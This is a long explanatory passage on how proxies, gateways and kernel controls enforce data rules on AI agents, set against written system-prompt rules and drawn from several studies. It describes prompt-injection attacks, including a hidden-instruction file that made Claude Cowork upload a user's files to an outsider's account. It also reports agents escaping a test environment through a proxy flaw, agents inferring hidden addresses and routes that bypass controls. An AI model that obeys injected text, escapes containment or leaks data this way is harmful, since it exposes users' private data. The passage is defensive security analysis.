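Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, developed a method for measuring which actions a control checks. The researchers, who work at AIFT in Singapore and the bank Standard Chartered, first listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. The routes include tool calls, programs that the agent starts, direct network connections and jobs that it schedules for later. The researchers then worked out which routes a control could check from each of several positions:

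| Position of the control | Routes it always checks, out of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 | The tool call and its arguments |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | The tool call and its arguments |
| The harness's permission system | 5 | The tool call, its arguments and the session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and which program acted |

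The counts leave out routes that a control checks only in some setups. No single position in the table is enough for the support assistant. A gateway can apply the recipient rule but covers few routes, while a kernel control covers nearly all of them but can't read an email's recipient from a tool call.

Toyoda and colleagues then tested these predictions with real products. They replayed the same 15 actions through an agent harness called Pi, without a language model, so that every run was identical. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and they compared its record with the control's log to classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" meant that something other than the policy, such as a network block, had stopped the action.

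One test combined Pi's permission system with a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The two controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed credentials, took effect without any check. Adding the gateway gave the developer more information about some tool calls but didn't cover any new routes, because both controls examined only tool calls. In a separate test with the gateway, blocking direct network access stopped both direct network actions.

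The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, checked fewer actions than a control in the kernel could. It checked seven of the 15 actions and stopped one of them by killing a program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message. Toyoda and colleagues say their tests confirmed their predictions, but the table lists tool calls that a kernel control could check and ActPlane didn't. They explain that the table gives the most a kernel control could cover, and that a product covers less if it doesn't monitor every kind of event.

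These results show which actions each control checks, not how secure it is, because a control can check an action and still make the wrong decision. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table is based on reasoning about how the controls work. Pi's permission system ran without a sandbox, and a sandbox might have blocked some of the eight unchecked actions.

Some of the untested routes could still affect the support assistant. The Model Context Protocol lets a server offer documents that an agent's software can read without a tool call. If the company's ticket server offered tickets this way, a gateway that checked only tool calls could let project B's tickets through. The assistant might also hand part of its work to a second agent. The gateway would cover that agent only if the developer had connected that agent too.

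Five of the routes bypass every control outside the kernel, according to the researchers' analysis. One is a program that keeps running after its tool call ends, and another is a job the agent gives to a scheduler. A gateway might approve the call that sets up the job, but it doesn't check what the job does when it runs later.

### The proxy as a target

Even if every action passes through the proxy, an attacker may be able to take over the proxy itself. The proxy accepts requests from an agent that isn't fully trusted, and it usually has more network access than the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment through a flaw in a package proxy they were allowed to reach, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's disclosures.

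A package proxy downloads software for machines that have no direct internet access. Its job differs from that of a proxy that enforces a developer's rules, but both can give an attacker access that the agent lacks. GitLab concludes that developers who add a service to an allowlist should consider what that service can reach as well as what data the agent could send to it.

GitLab recommends blocking proxy functions that ordinary clients never use, such as administration pages. It also recommends limiting the proxy's own connections to the services it needs and watching for unusual traffic, such as large outbound transfers. The support assistant's gateway needs to reach only Jira and the mail service, so a firewall could block all its other connections. If the gateway's Jira account can read only project A, an attacker who takes over the gateway can't use that account to read project B's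 tickets. But the attacker could send email to anyone, because the recipient rule exists only in the gateway's policy.

### Upkeep and tests

A small team that builds its own proxy also has to maintain it. Every new tool needs a rule, and every new program may need its own certificate settings. V7 also found that when a connection from the proxy to an outside service died silently, Linux could take about two hours to detect it, while the agent kept waiting for a reply. V7 changed the proxy's settings to detect dead connections within seconds.

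Even a large vendor can break its own setup. On 3 June 2026, flows in GitLab projects with the default agent setup couldn't start when the sandbox was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) attributes this to a change in the default configuration and to the sandbox's proxy, which didn't support WebSocket, a way of keeping a two-way connection open. The failure didn't expose any flows, because they never ran. But a small team with the same problem might turn the sandbox off to get its agents working and then forget to turn it back on.

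An update or a typing mistake can also switch a control off. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues report trying, so a routine kernel update could leave a developer without it. In September 2026, GitHub released a tool that checks companies' settings files for its coding assistant, Copilot. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that badly formed settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

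The simplest way to find such a failure is to try something the policy forbids. Before every run, Toyoda and colleagues' software attempted an action that the control had to refuse, and the run went ahead only if the action was blocked and the refusal appeared in the control's log. The support assistant's harness could do the same by requesting a ticket from project B before each session and stopping if the request succeeded.

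That test covers only one route. The developer should also test from inside the agent's environment, using a name lookup, a connection over IPv6 and a program that ignores proxy settings. An engineer writing on haitmg.pl ran the same test code in all three network modes of AWS's Code Interpreter and tried to look up both AWS and outside hostnames. GitLab recommends a test flow that prints evidence of what it could reach, because an allowlist in a settings file may not be enforced.

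Two further tests can reveal gaps that a refused request would miss. The developer can stop the proxy and check whether the agent can still reach Jira or the mail service. If it can, it has another route. The developer can also compare the proxy's log with the firewall's record of outgoing connections from the agent's environment. Any connection in that record that didn't go to the proxy bypassed it. Both tests are worth repeating after each update to the agent, its container or the operating system, since any of these updates can open a gap even if the policy stays the same.

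## How can private data leak through requests that a proxy allows?

Suppose the support assistant's developer has closed those gaps, so every action now passes through the gateway. The assistant is working on A-101, a customer's ticket about a failing export, and again reads A-87. Another customer had pasted a few rows of the file she was exporting into A-87, including her clients' names and phone numbers. The assistant then emails the A-101 customer an explanation of the fix and includes those rows as an example.

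The gateway allows every step because both tickets belong to project A, the reply contains no email address, and the gateway filled in the recipient itself. The assistant has sent one customer's data to another without breaking any of the three rules.

### What a request leaves out

A web request or tool call contains a destination, an operation and some content, but not the history of that content. For example, an assistant might email a customer rows of private data. The email reveals nothing if she pasted those rows into her own ticket, but it could be a leak if the assistant got them elsewhere. A proxy that receives only the email can't distinguish the two cases, so it either allows the leak or blocks a harmless reply. It would need a record of where each piece of text came from, which some research systems are designed to keep.

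A request doesn't show its purpose either. The tool call is the same whether the assistant reads A-87 to solve A-101, which is part of its job, or because a customer asked which other companies use the product, which isn't. Two legitimate calls can together leak a record even without an attacker, so Millstone and colleagues advise developers to remove or restrict part of the route the data takes instead of relying on the model to detect the leak. For example, the ticket tool could return only the description of the fix when the assistant opens another customer's ticket.

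These leaks are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that after a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. The support assistant's log would show a reply to the right customer about the right ticket.

### How files could leave Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a leak of this kind. Its virtual machine could reach a folder chosen by the user and the network addresses on an allowlist. The list had to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork needs it to reach its model. But that API also stores files in whichever account the request's key belongs to.

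Willison (2026) reported on 14 January, in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, that the security company PromptArmor had built an attack that used this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an outsider's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Cowork's egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

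Two days later, Apostol (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. The weakness may have been known before Cowork's release. ThreatCluster's *Claude Cowork Vulnerable to File Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, a brief summary of The Register's reporting, dates the weakness's first disclosure to October 2025.

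Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy rejects an outsider's key and blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It sits inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy.

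The fix works without examining the files, because an upload that carries the session's token can't end up in a stranger's account. The support assistant's developer could do something similar if the company uses a mail provider that serves many companies. The gateway would attach the company's credential to every request and discard any other, so nobody could use the assistant to send data through an outsider's account. But this wouldn't stop the email about A-101, which goes out through the company's own account.

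### Anthropic's two lessons

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that address, whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. A developer reviewing an entry therefore has to check which of those functions accept data and who can read the data afterwards.

Suppose the support assistant has a shell, and an egress proxy lets it reach Jira, where the company keeps its tickets. Jira accepts comments, and the customer who opened a ticket may be able to read the comments on it. If the assistant copied a customer record into a comment, the record could reach someone outside the company without the assistant sending an email.

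The second lesson is to be wary of custom components. Across Anthropic's products, the standard isolation layers held, including gVisor and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), but the custom allowlist proxy failed. Three vulnerabilities reported in Claude Code also came from Anthropic's own code, which processed a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic's explanation is that widely used isolation software has survived far more attacks than anything a single team builds.

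This explanation fits the Claude Code cases better than it fits Cowork. Cowork's proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. Squid, the standard proxy program that INNOQ's developer used, would have let the same upload through with the same allowlist. The virtual machine's task was also simpler, because it involved containing programs, not determining whose account a file was going to. Anthropic's remedy was another custom proxy. A small team can use standard software for isolation and for routing traffic, but it still has to write the rules about its own data and should review those most carefully.

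### Filtering what comes back

The gateway already hides email addresses in tool results before the agent reads them, and it could hide other private data too. The model can't quote hidden data, but it can occasionally reconstruct it from the rest of the result.

Removal is reliable when a result consists of records with named fields. If a customer record has an `email` field, the gateway can delete it every time. In the proxy that Millstone and colleagues designed, the response passes through several steps:

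1. The proxy drops records that the agent may not read.
2. It deletes forbidden fields from the remaining records.
3. It masks sensitive values in the remaining text.
4. It cleans up the rest of the response, such as error messages, which can also reveal information.

The researchers guarantee that a deleted field's value won't appear in that field of the response, but they describe pattern matching in free text as "best effort".

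The most useful part of a ticket is the description, which is free text. Pattern matching can find a payment card number in it, but not a customer's explanation that she missed a payment because she was in hospital. Deleting the whole description would protect her, but the assistant needs it to answer the ticket.

Filtering can also mislead the agent. If the gateway silently drops project B's tickets from a search, the assistant may tell a customer that nobody else has reported her fault. But if the gateway says it hid three results, it reveals that they exist. For the support assistant, a neutral message that the search covers only project A would avoid both problems.

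#### Few tools declare their output

The gateway can delete a field only if it can locate it. An MCP tool must declare what input it takes, but an output schema, which describes the form of its results, is optional. The protocol didn't support output schemas until a revision in mid-2025.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, measured how many MCP tools declare their input and output. They searched GitHub for MCP servers, ranked the results by stars and selected 100 by hand. Their software then connected to each server and collected its tool descriptions, 1,856 in total. All of the tools declared their input, but only 234 (12.6%) declared their output.

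That percentage may not hold for MCP tools in general, because such figures vary greatly with the servers sampled. MCP tools can have annotations, which are optional labels for properties such as whether a tool only reads data. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its random sample had no annotations. The share was 41.5% in an earlier hand-picked sample and 82.5% in Shi and colleagues' sample of popular servers.

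Many servers don't send structured results at all. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, examined the code of 22 popular servers:

| What the server sent | Servers | What a gateway can do |
|---|---|---|
| Text in JSON, a standard data format | 8 | Convert it back into fields, if someone has worked out what they mean |
| Other text, such as prose | 10 | Mostly search for patterns |
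| Structured data with accompanying text | 3 | Delete fields, but also check the text for the same values |
| JSON text, after dropping a schema declared in the code | 1 | The same as for other JSON text |

The survey chose servers to show different approaches, so the counts don't estimate how common each one is.

Millstone and colleagues describe two remedies for an existing server. Its owner can add a schema, or the developer can supply one through software placed in front of the server and update the schema as the results change. The support assistant's developer can avoid the problem by writing the three tools and choosing what they return. The problem would come back if the company connected a tool server written by someone else.

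A schema doesn't help with the contents of free text, however. It might define a description field for tickets, but it can't show that a given description contains a stranger's phone number.

### Asking a model to judge each request

A proxy can use a language model to interpret text that pattern matching can't. The financial technology company Brex built *CrabTrap*, an open-source intercepting proxy, for its own agents. CrabTrap first compares each request's URL and method with fixed rules, and rules that deny a request take priority over rules that allow it. If no rule matches, CrabTrap sends the request to a language model with a policy written in plain English. The model returns a decision to allow or deny the request, with a reason.

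For the support assistant, the policy could allow replies to include personal details only about the customer who opened the ticket. A model could detect that the rows from A-87 look like somebody else's client list. A fixed rule against phone numbers would block that email too, but it would also block a reply confirming the customer's own number.

The model still has no record of where the text came from. It can guess from the text that the rows belong to someone else, but a single phone number gives it little evidence. The developer could improve its guesses by including the original ticket and the customer's record with each request.

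Brex reports that in one production use, the model checked fewer than 3% of requests because the company had turned common patterns into fixed rules. This keeps delays short, but the fixed rules don't examine the content of a request. If the support assistant sends all its replies to the same URL, a developer who saves time by always allowing that URL stops the model from checking the requests most likely to leak data.

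#### Errors and injected text

A model judge can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Brex has a tool that drafts a policy from an agent's past traffic. After a few days of traffic, its policies matched human judgement on "the vast majority" of requests that the tool hadn't used to draft them. Brex doesn't give the exact agreement rate or the rate of missed leaks. A judge can also miss many leaks despite high agreement. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time. A policy drafted from past traffic may also permit leaks that were already happening, so someone has to review it.

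An attacker may also be able to influence the judge, because the requests it reads can contain the attacker's text, such as a malicious ticket quoted in the assistant's reply. CrabTrap encodes each request as data before giving it to the model, and Brex says this prevents prompt injection. The encoding does keep text in a request from being mistaken for part of the surrounding structure. But the model still reads the text, and models don't reliably separate instructions from data. The gateway's check on a ticket's project doesn't have this weakness.

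The judge may also not receive the whole request. CrabTrap shortens long requests, warning the judge when it does, and replaces some uploads with a summary. The judge may therefore approve an attachment without reading all of it.

*AgentTrust* (2026), a research system, also applies fixed rules first and uses a model for ambiguous actions. To save time, it stores the model's verdicts and reuses them for identical requests, so a wrong verdict can recur until it expires. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* can also check tool results before the agent's model reads them. Anthropic runs this kind of check with a small, fast model and accepts the added delay. The check might catch hidden instructions in a ticket before the assistant acts on them, but the checking model has to read the attacker's text first.

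The harm from a wrong approval depends on whether the judge replaces strict rules or adds to them. In CrabTrap, the judge decides on requests that a strict allowlist would refuse, so a mistake can leak data that the allowlist would have protected. Brex accepts this risk because it found that existing restrictions either kept agents from doing their jobs or took too much work to maintain. The support assistant's gateway could instead apply its fixed rules first and send the judge only the emails that pass. A wrong approval would then leave customers no worse protected than without the judge, although a wrong refusal would still delay a reply.

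### The proxy's own store of private data

A proxy that protects private data also collects it. The support assistant's gateway has to read every reply in plain text to apply the address rule, and it also holds the credentials for Jira and the mail service. If it logs full requests, the log becomes a second archive of the company's correspondence with its customers.

CrabTrap stores every request in a searchable database. A developer can replay requests still in the database against a draft policy to see which decisions would change. If the model judge runs on an outside company's servers, that company also receives the content of the requests.

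Millstone and colleagues warn that logs of tool calls and approvals can also reveal how individual employees use an agent. They recommend telling workers what the system records, limiting who can see the logs and keeping them out of employment decisions.

Developers still have good reasons to keep logs. Brex used its logs to find requests that wasted time, then removed some of its agents' tools. Isolation makes logs more important, because it can also block a company's security software. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why that software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

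A company can reduce these risks and keep the proxy. Millstone and colleagues recommend that logs contain as little as possible, stay separate for each customer organization and expire soon. The logs should still have enough detail to trace important approvals and policy changes, without copying sensitive values. The support assistant's gateway could record the time, ticket number, tool and decision for each call, and leave out the text of the email. If a customer complained months later and the company still had the record, it could find that the run for A-101 had also read A-87, then look for the email in its mail system.

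Storing credentials and logs in different systems also means that someone who copies the logs doesn't get the credentials. Limiting what each credential permits reduces the damage if one does leak. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a token with limited permissions for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's credentials. Similarly, the gateway's mail credential could allow sending but not reading, so a thief couldn't use it to search old email.

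None of these measures protects data from an attacker who controls the gateway, because the gateway has to read messages to check their contents. The developer can limit what such an attacker sees by decrypting only the traffic that the rules need to inspect. For the support assistant, that means inspecting calls to Jira and the mail service, and filtering all other traffic by destination alone.

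## Which works better when both are tested on the same tasks?

In an August 2026 experiment, Millstone and colleagues gave agents the same tasks with written rules alone and with those rules plus Redpanda's policy proxy. The proxy prevented nearly all the violations that occurred with the written rules alone. The size of that advantage depends on what counts as a violation. The proxy also blocked some of the work that users had requested.

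### How the Redpanda experiment worked

Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks for mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a service companies use to manage IT requests. The mock versions held invented records and logged which data reached the model and what changed in each service. Every trial started with a fresh copy of the records.

The main comparison used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each model ran the tasks in three configurations:

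- with a short prompt about its role and tools, and no rules about data
- with six written rules about handling data
- with the six rules and the proxy, which can refuse a call, narrow a search, remove records or fields from a result, mask values and block certain changes

The researchers also tested five further configurations on Sonnet alone, bringing the total to 17 combinations of model and configuration. They ran each task three times in each combination, for 3,621 trials. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns.

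A trial counted as a *trace failure* if the logs showed that protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect in one of the services.

A trial counted as *safe-useful* if the agent finished the allowed work using the expected tool, had no trace failure and didn't reveal a protected fact by paraphrasing it. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, judged whether the agent had finished the work and whether it had revealed anything. The figures below come from Claude Opus 4.8, the primary judge, unless the text mentions GPT-5.

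### What the written rules changed

These are the combined results for the four models:

| Outcome | No rules | Six written rules | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled, whether allowed or not | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
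| Safe-useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules made agents much less likely to repeat a protected value in their answers, but barely changed how often protected data reached the model. When an agent requests a record, the service returns all of it, so a secret note is in the context before the model can apply a rule about it. The rules had only a modest effect on forbidden changes, although the model could have avoided those by not proposing them.

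For a developer who cares only about what customers read, most of the benefit arguably came from the written rules. They lowered exact disclosure by 23.8 percentage points, and the proxy lowered it by another 3.5. But data in the agent's context can still do harm later, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can make it send out anything it has already read.

The trace-failure measure counts data in the agent's context as a failure even if the agent never repeats them. About nine in ten failures under written rules involved such data. A written rule can prevent this kind of failure only by stopping the agent from making the call, so the measure favours a proxy that filters results.

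### Why the paired estimate is smaller

Adding the proxy cut trace failures from 57.6% to 0.2%, a drop of 57.4 percentage points. The study's main estimate of the reduction is smaller, at 41.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

The two figures differ because the 71 tasks are spread unevenly across 35 scenarios. Twenty-three scenarios contain one task each, while the largest contains 12. The raw difference weights every trial equally, so the largest scenario counts about 12 times as much as a scenario with one task. For the main estimate, the researchers compared each task with and without the proxy, averaged the differences within each scenario and then weighted every scenario equally.

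For example, suppose there were five scenarios, one with 12 tasks and four with one task each. If the proxy prevented a failure in all 12 tasks of the large scenario and in one of the small ones, it would have helped in 13 of 16 tasks, or 81%, but the average over the five scenarios would be 40%. In the real experiment, the proxy also made more difference in the larger scenarios.

The 41.2-point estimate is the better guide to how the proxy might perform in a new scenario, because 12 variations on one situation provide less evidence than 12 different situations. The interval is wide, but no single scenario was responsible for the result. The proxy did better than the written rules in 23 of the 34 scenarios that the researchers could compare and tied in the other 11. The estimated reduction was at least 32.4 points for every model.

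The proxy seemed to work about as well without the written rules as with them. On Sonnet, it cut trace failures from 59.5% to 1.0% without them and from 61.9% to 0.0% with them. The simulated attacker caused a trace failure in 74.9% of completed runs with written rules alone and in 0.9% with the proxy. Most failures under written rules occurred in tasks without the attacker. By subtraction, agents failed in roughly half the trials of those 51 tasks.

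### How much work did the proxy prevent?

The share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% when the researchers added the proxy. This measure includes forbidden requests among the tasks. If a customer asks the support assistant to copy a colleague into a reply, doing so fulfills the request but breaks the recipient rule. Some of the fall therefore comes from the proxy blocking requests it was meant to block.

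The researchers expected the proxy to refuse the requested call in ten tasks and hold it for approval in two. Agents with the proxy fulfilled none of these 12 tasks, which make up 16.9% of the total. The 12 tasks can account for at most 16.9 points of the 18.2-point fall, even if agents without the proxy fulfilled all of them. The proxy therefore probably also prevented some work on tasks that it should have allowed in part, but the researchers don't report enough detail to measure how much.

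Safe-useful completion rose from 22.0% with written rules alone to 58.9% with the proxy. When each scenario counts equally, the estimated gain is 21.8 points (interval 9.5 to 35.2), or 19.1 points using the second judge's scores. About 97% of the tasks fulfilled with the proxy were also safe-useful, compared with about 28% with written rules alone.

The researchers expected the proxy to leave the call and its result unchanged in only five of the 71 tasks. Agents with the proxy fulfilled those five in 90.0% of trials, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the proxy would interfere with harmless requests.

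### Which controls did the proxy need?

The researchers also tested Sonnet with the six rules and simpler versions of the proxy, adding controls in stages:

| Controls in the proxy | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse calls, narrow searches and filter records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also remove fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also mask whole fields and block changes to some fields | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
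| Also mask patterns in free text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With written rules alone, 38.1% of Sonnet's trials had no trace failure. The simplest proxy improved on that by less than nine percentage points. It could keep whole records from the agent, but couldn't hide a sensitive field in a record the agent was allowed to read. A homemade proxy that only accepts or refuses calls might therefore perform much more like the simplest proxy than like the full one.

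The support assistant's project rule needs only the simplest controls, but its address rule needs masking. The 100% in the last row means only that the patterns matched the values in these tasks.

### Can a second model check the answers instead?

Another configuration kept the six written rules and added a reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, that could replace the agent's messages before the user read them. On Sonnet, the reviewer did much worse than the full proxy:

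| Outcome on Sonnet | Rules and reviewer | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Safe-useful | 19.7% | 63.0% |

The reviewer read the agent's messages only after the tools had run, so it couldn't remove data from the agent's context or undo a change. It sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal, and it needed 930 extra model calls, while the proxy needed none. But the test covered only one reviewer, which ran after the tool calls. A model that checked tool calls before they ran, as Brex's CrabTrap does with web requests, could have stopped some of the forbidden changes.

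### What still leaked

Across 1,065 trials with the full proxy, four answers contained an exact protected email address that the proxy had kept from the model. The agents had inferred it from a person's visible name and the usual format of the organisation's addresses, sometimes while explaining why they wouldn't disclose it. The proxy didn't check the agents' final answers. The support assistant sends its answers through the email tool, so its gateway could catch a guessed address written in the usual form.

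In a separate trial, an agent learned about hidden addresses from row counts. The proxy removed the addresses from search results, but the service still matched searches against them, so the number of matching rows revealed whether a hidden address contained the search text. The logs recorded no trace failure because no protected value had appeared anywhere. The primary judge marked the answer as a disclosure, while the second judge found only that it revealed the existence or kind of protected data.

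If the support assistant's customer lookup can search by email address, hiding addresses in the results would leave the same gap. These leaks were rare in the experiment, where the simulated attacker had no information about the proxy's policy or how it worked. An attacker who knew about the row counts could look for such leaks deliberately.

### How well does the result hold up?

Redpanda has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) advertises a production version of the proxy and calls any policy that an agent can see "a suggestion". The researchers fixed the tasks and scoring before the main run and released the transcripts and analysis code, so outsiders can check the calculations. However, Redpanda's staff defined failure and chose tasks in which a policy would usually matter.

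The tests used mock services, one of which mishandled searches to which the proxy had added conditions. This affected 116 trials of the main comparison, but excluding them changes the estimated reduction in trace failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Some trials also lacked a security result, but the reduction is still 33.8 points under the worst assumption about them. The safe-useful figures are less certain because no person checked the judges' decisions. The judges agreed with each other in 87.2% of cases on whether a task was fulfilled.

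A more serious limit for other developers is that the researchers had written detailed descriptions of Jira's and ServiceNow's operations and fields for the proxy by hand, and had labelled the sensitive ones. Most MCP tools don't declare the structure of their results, so a small team would have to do similar work for each tool.

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Atlassian researchers tested five models on 60 risky requests, such as sharing a folder that contained a document meant only for the human resources department. Nothing the agents read marked the document as restricted. Adding general written rules cut violations from 286 of 300 trials to 122, a reduction of 57%. In the runs without those rules, a simple filter that looked for sensitive words and numbers would have blocked 40% of the violations, and a checker with full information about documents and contacts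 would have blocked 88%. The written rules did better in this test than the simple filter, which ran outside the model and lacked the necessary facts, though the researchers caution that the filter doesn't represent commercial products.

The four models in Redpanda's experiment are also no longer the newest. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5 on requests designed to produce forbidden tool calls. The model made at least one forbidden call in more than 98% of these cases when its prompt contained no policy, and in 13% to 15% when it contained the policy. A newer model might therefore propose fewer forbidden changes than those four did, but it would still receive every field that a permitted tool returned.

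### A proxy that hides forbidden tools

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares written rules with a simpler proxy that controls only which tools an agent can use. Uppala, an independent researcher, labelled 507 tools by area, such as payments or analytics, and wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool from an area that was off limits to it. In one task, someone who claims to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent for an urgent refund.

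Each model ran the tasks in three configurations. It had the tools from both areas with no rule, the same tools with a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, or only the permitted tools because the proxy had removed the others. These are the shares of tasks in which it chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No rule | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
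| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, as Uppala acknowledges. The proxy also checks each call in case the model names a hidden tool. The useful finding is that the written allowlist's effect varied so much between models. However, two of the three models are small and old, and Uppala tried only one version of the prompt.

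The test also required the model to call a tool every time, so it couldn't decline. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the allowlist in its prompt, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Some of Haiku's 11.5% may therefore come from having to choose a tool. But Haiku also completed fewer than one in five harmless requests in every configuration, so it may have tended not to call tools for any kind of request.

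On 140 harmless requests, replacing the written allowlist with the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and barely changed Haiku's. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so Qwen's lower score came from how it behaved with a different list of tools. Uppala warns against treating these differences as a measure of how much the proxy reduces success.

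Hiding tools wouldn't enforce any of the support assistant's three rules, which all restrict how it uses tools that it needs for its job.

Both Uppala and Millstone et al. found that written rules reduced violations without eliminating them, and that a proxy stopped almost every violation it could identify. The written rules helped much more in Uppala's tests, where an allowlist cut Llama's forbidden choices from 66.0% to 4.0%, than in Redpanda's, where rules cut trace failures only from 63.3% to 57.6%. Part of the reason is probably that a model chooses which tool to call but not which fields the tool returns. This can't fully explain the difference, because Redpanda's agents also chose whether to make forbidden changes, and the rules reduced those by only about a third.

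### Does enforcement always cost completed work?

Checking tool calls can help an agent complete more tasks correctly. Several researchers have tested this with τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a written policy. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), four fixed checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers haven't repeated that test. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar gain of 15 percentage points on the airline tasks, while the share of runs with a wrongful change fell by 19 points.

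These results look different from Redpanda's partly because the tests define success differently. An agent that cancels a flight against the airline's policy fails the τ²-bench task, so a check that blocks the cancellation can turn a failure into a success. Under Redpanda's "task fulfilled" measure, an agent gets credit for doing what the user asked even if the policy forbids it.

A restriction lowers success on harmless tasks much more when it blocks something those tasks require. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models with a gate that checks every tool call. In one set of tests, the policy let agents read data but not change it. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, where harmless requests didn't require changing data, the gate didn't reduce success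 on those requests.

Written rules can also prevent legitimate work. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers told agents to stop and ask before making certain changes. GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted side effects fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of goals it met also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. Some of the unmet goals might only be delayed if a user is there to answer. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 with a written policy refused about 9% of harmless requests.

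The wording of a refusal may also affect how much work an agent completes. On τ²-bench, the models that Sankar and colleagues tested completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 68.9% when the gate returned only a notice that it had blocked a call, and 70.9% when the notice also included the rule that applied and a suggestion for what to do. Four of the five models did better with the longer notice, but the largest did worse, so the support assistant's developer would need to test the gateway's error messages with the model the company uses.

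## What would repair the weaknesses of both?

A system-prompt rule works only if the model follows it, and a custom proxy can check only what appears in a request or a result. Researchers have proposed systems for three situations where both fall short: rules that depend on where data came from, services that lack detailed permissions, and tools with undocumented effects. All of these systems need someone to supply correct information about the data or the tools, and most are still prototypes.

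### Tracking where data came from

In an earlier example, the gateway let the support assistant copy a client list from ticket A-87 into a reply to another customer, because nothing in the email showed where the list had come from. Data-flow tracking records where data came from. It labels the data, passes the labels on to whatever the agent produces from it, and checks them before an action takes effect.

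*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FORGE that works this way. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a document from an outside vendor and emails the summary. The email may be safe if its body draws only on a public document, but it is unsafe if the body draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, because instructions hidden in the document may have led the agent to send out the file's contents.

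FORGE handles the example in three steps:

1. It records every message, tool call and tool result. The developer's rules label some of them, for example by marking a document as untrusted because of the folder it came from.
2. It records which earlier items each new item may depend on. An item receives the labels of everything it depends on, however many steps back.
3. Before the email goes out, it checks the recipient and the labels. If it refuses the email, it tells the agent why.

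In simplified form, the rules are:

```
untrusted(item) if item came from an untrusted source
untrusted(item) if item depends on an untrusted item

sensitive(item) if item came from a sensitive source
sensitive(item) if item depends on a sensitive item

refuse(email)   if recipient is external
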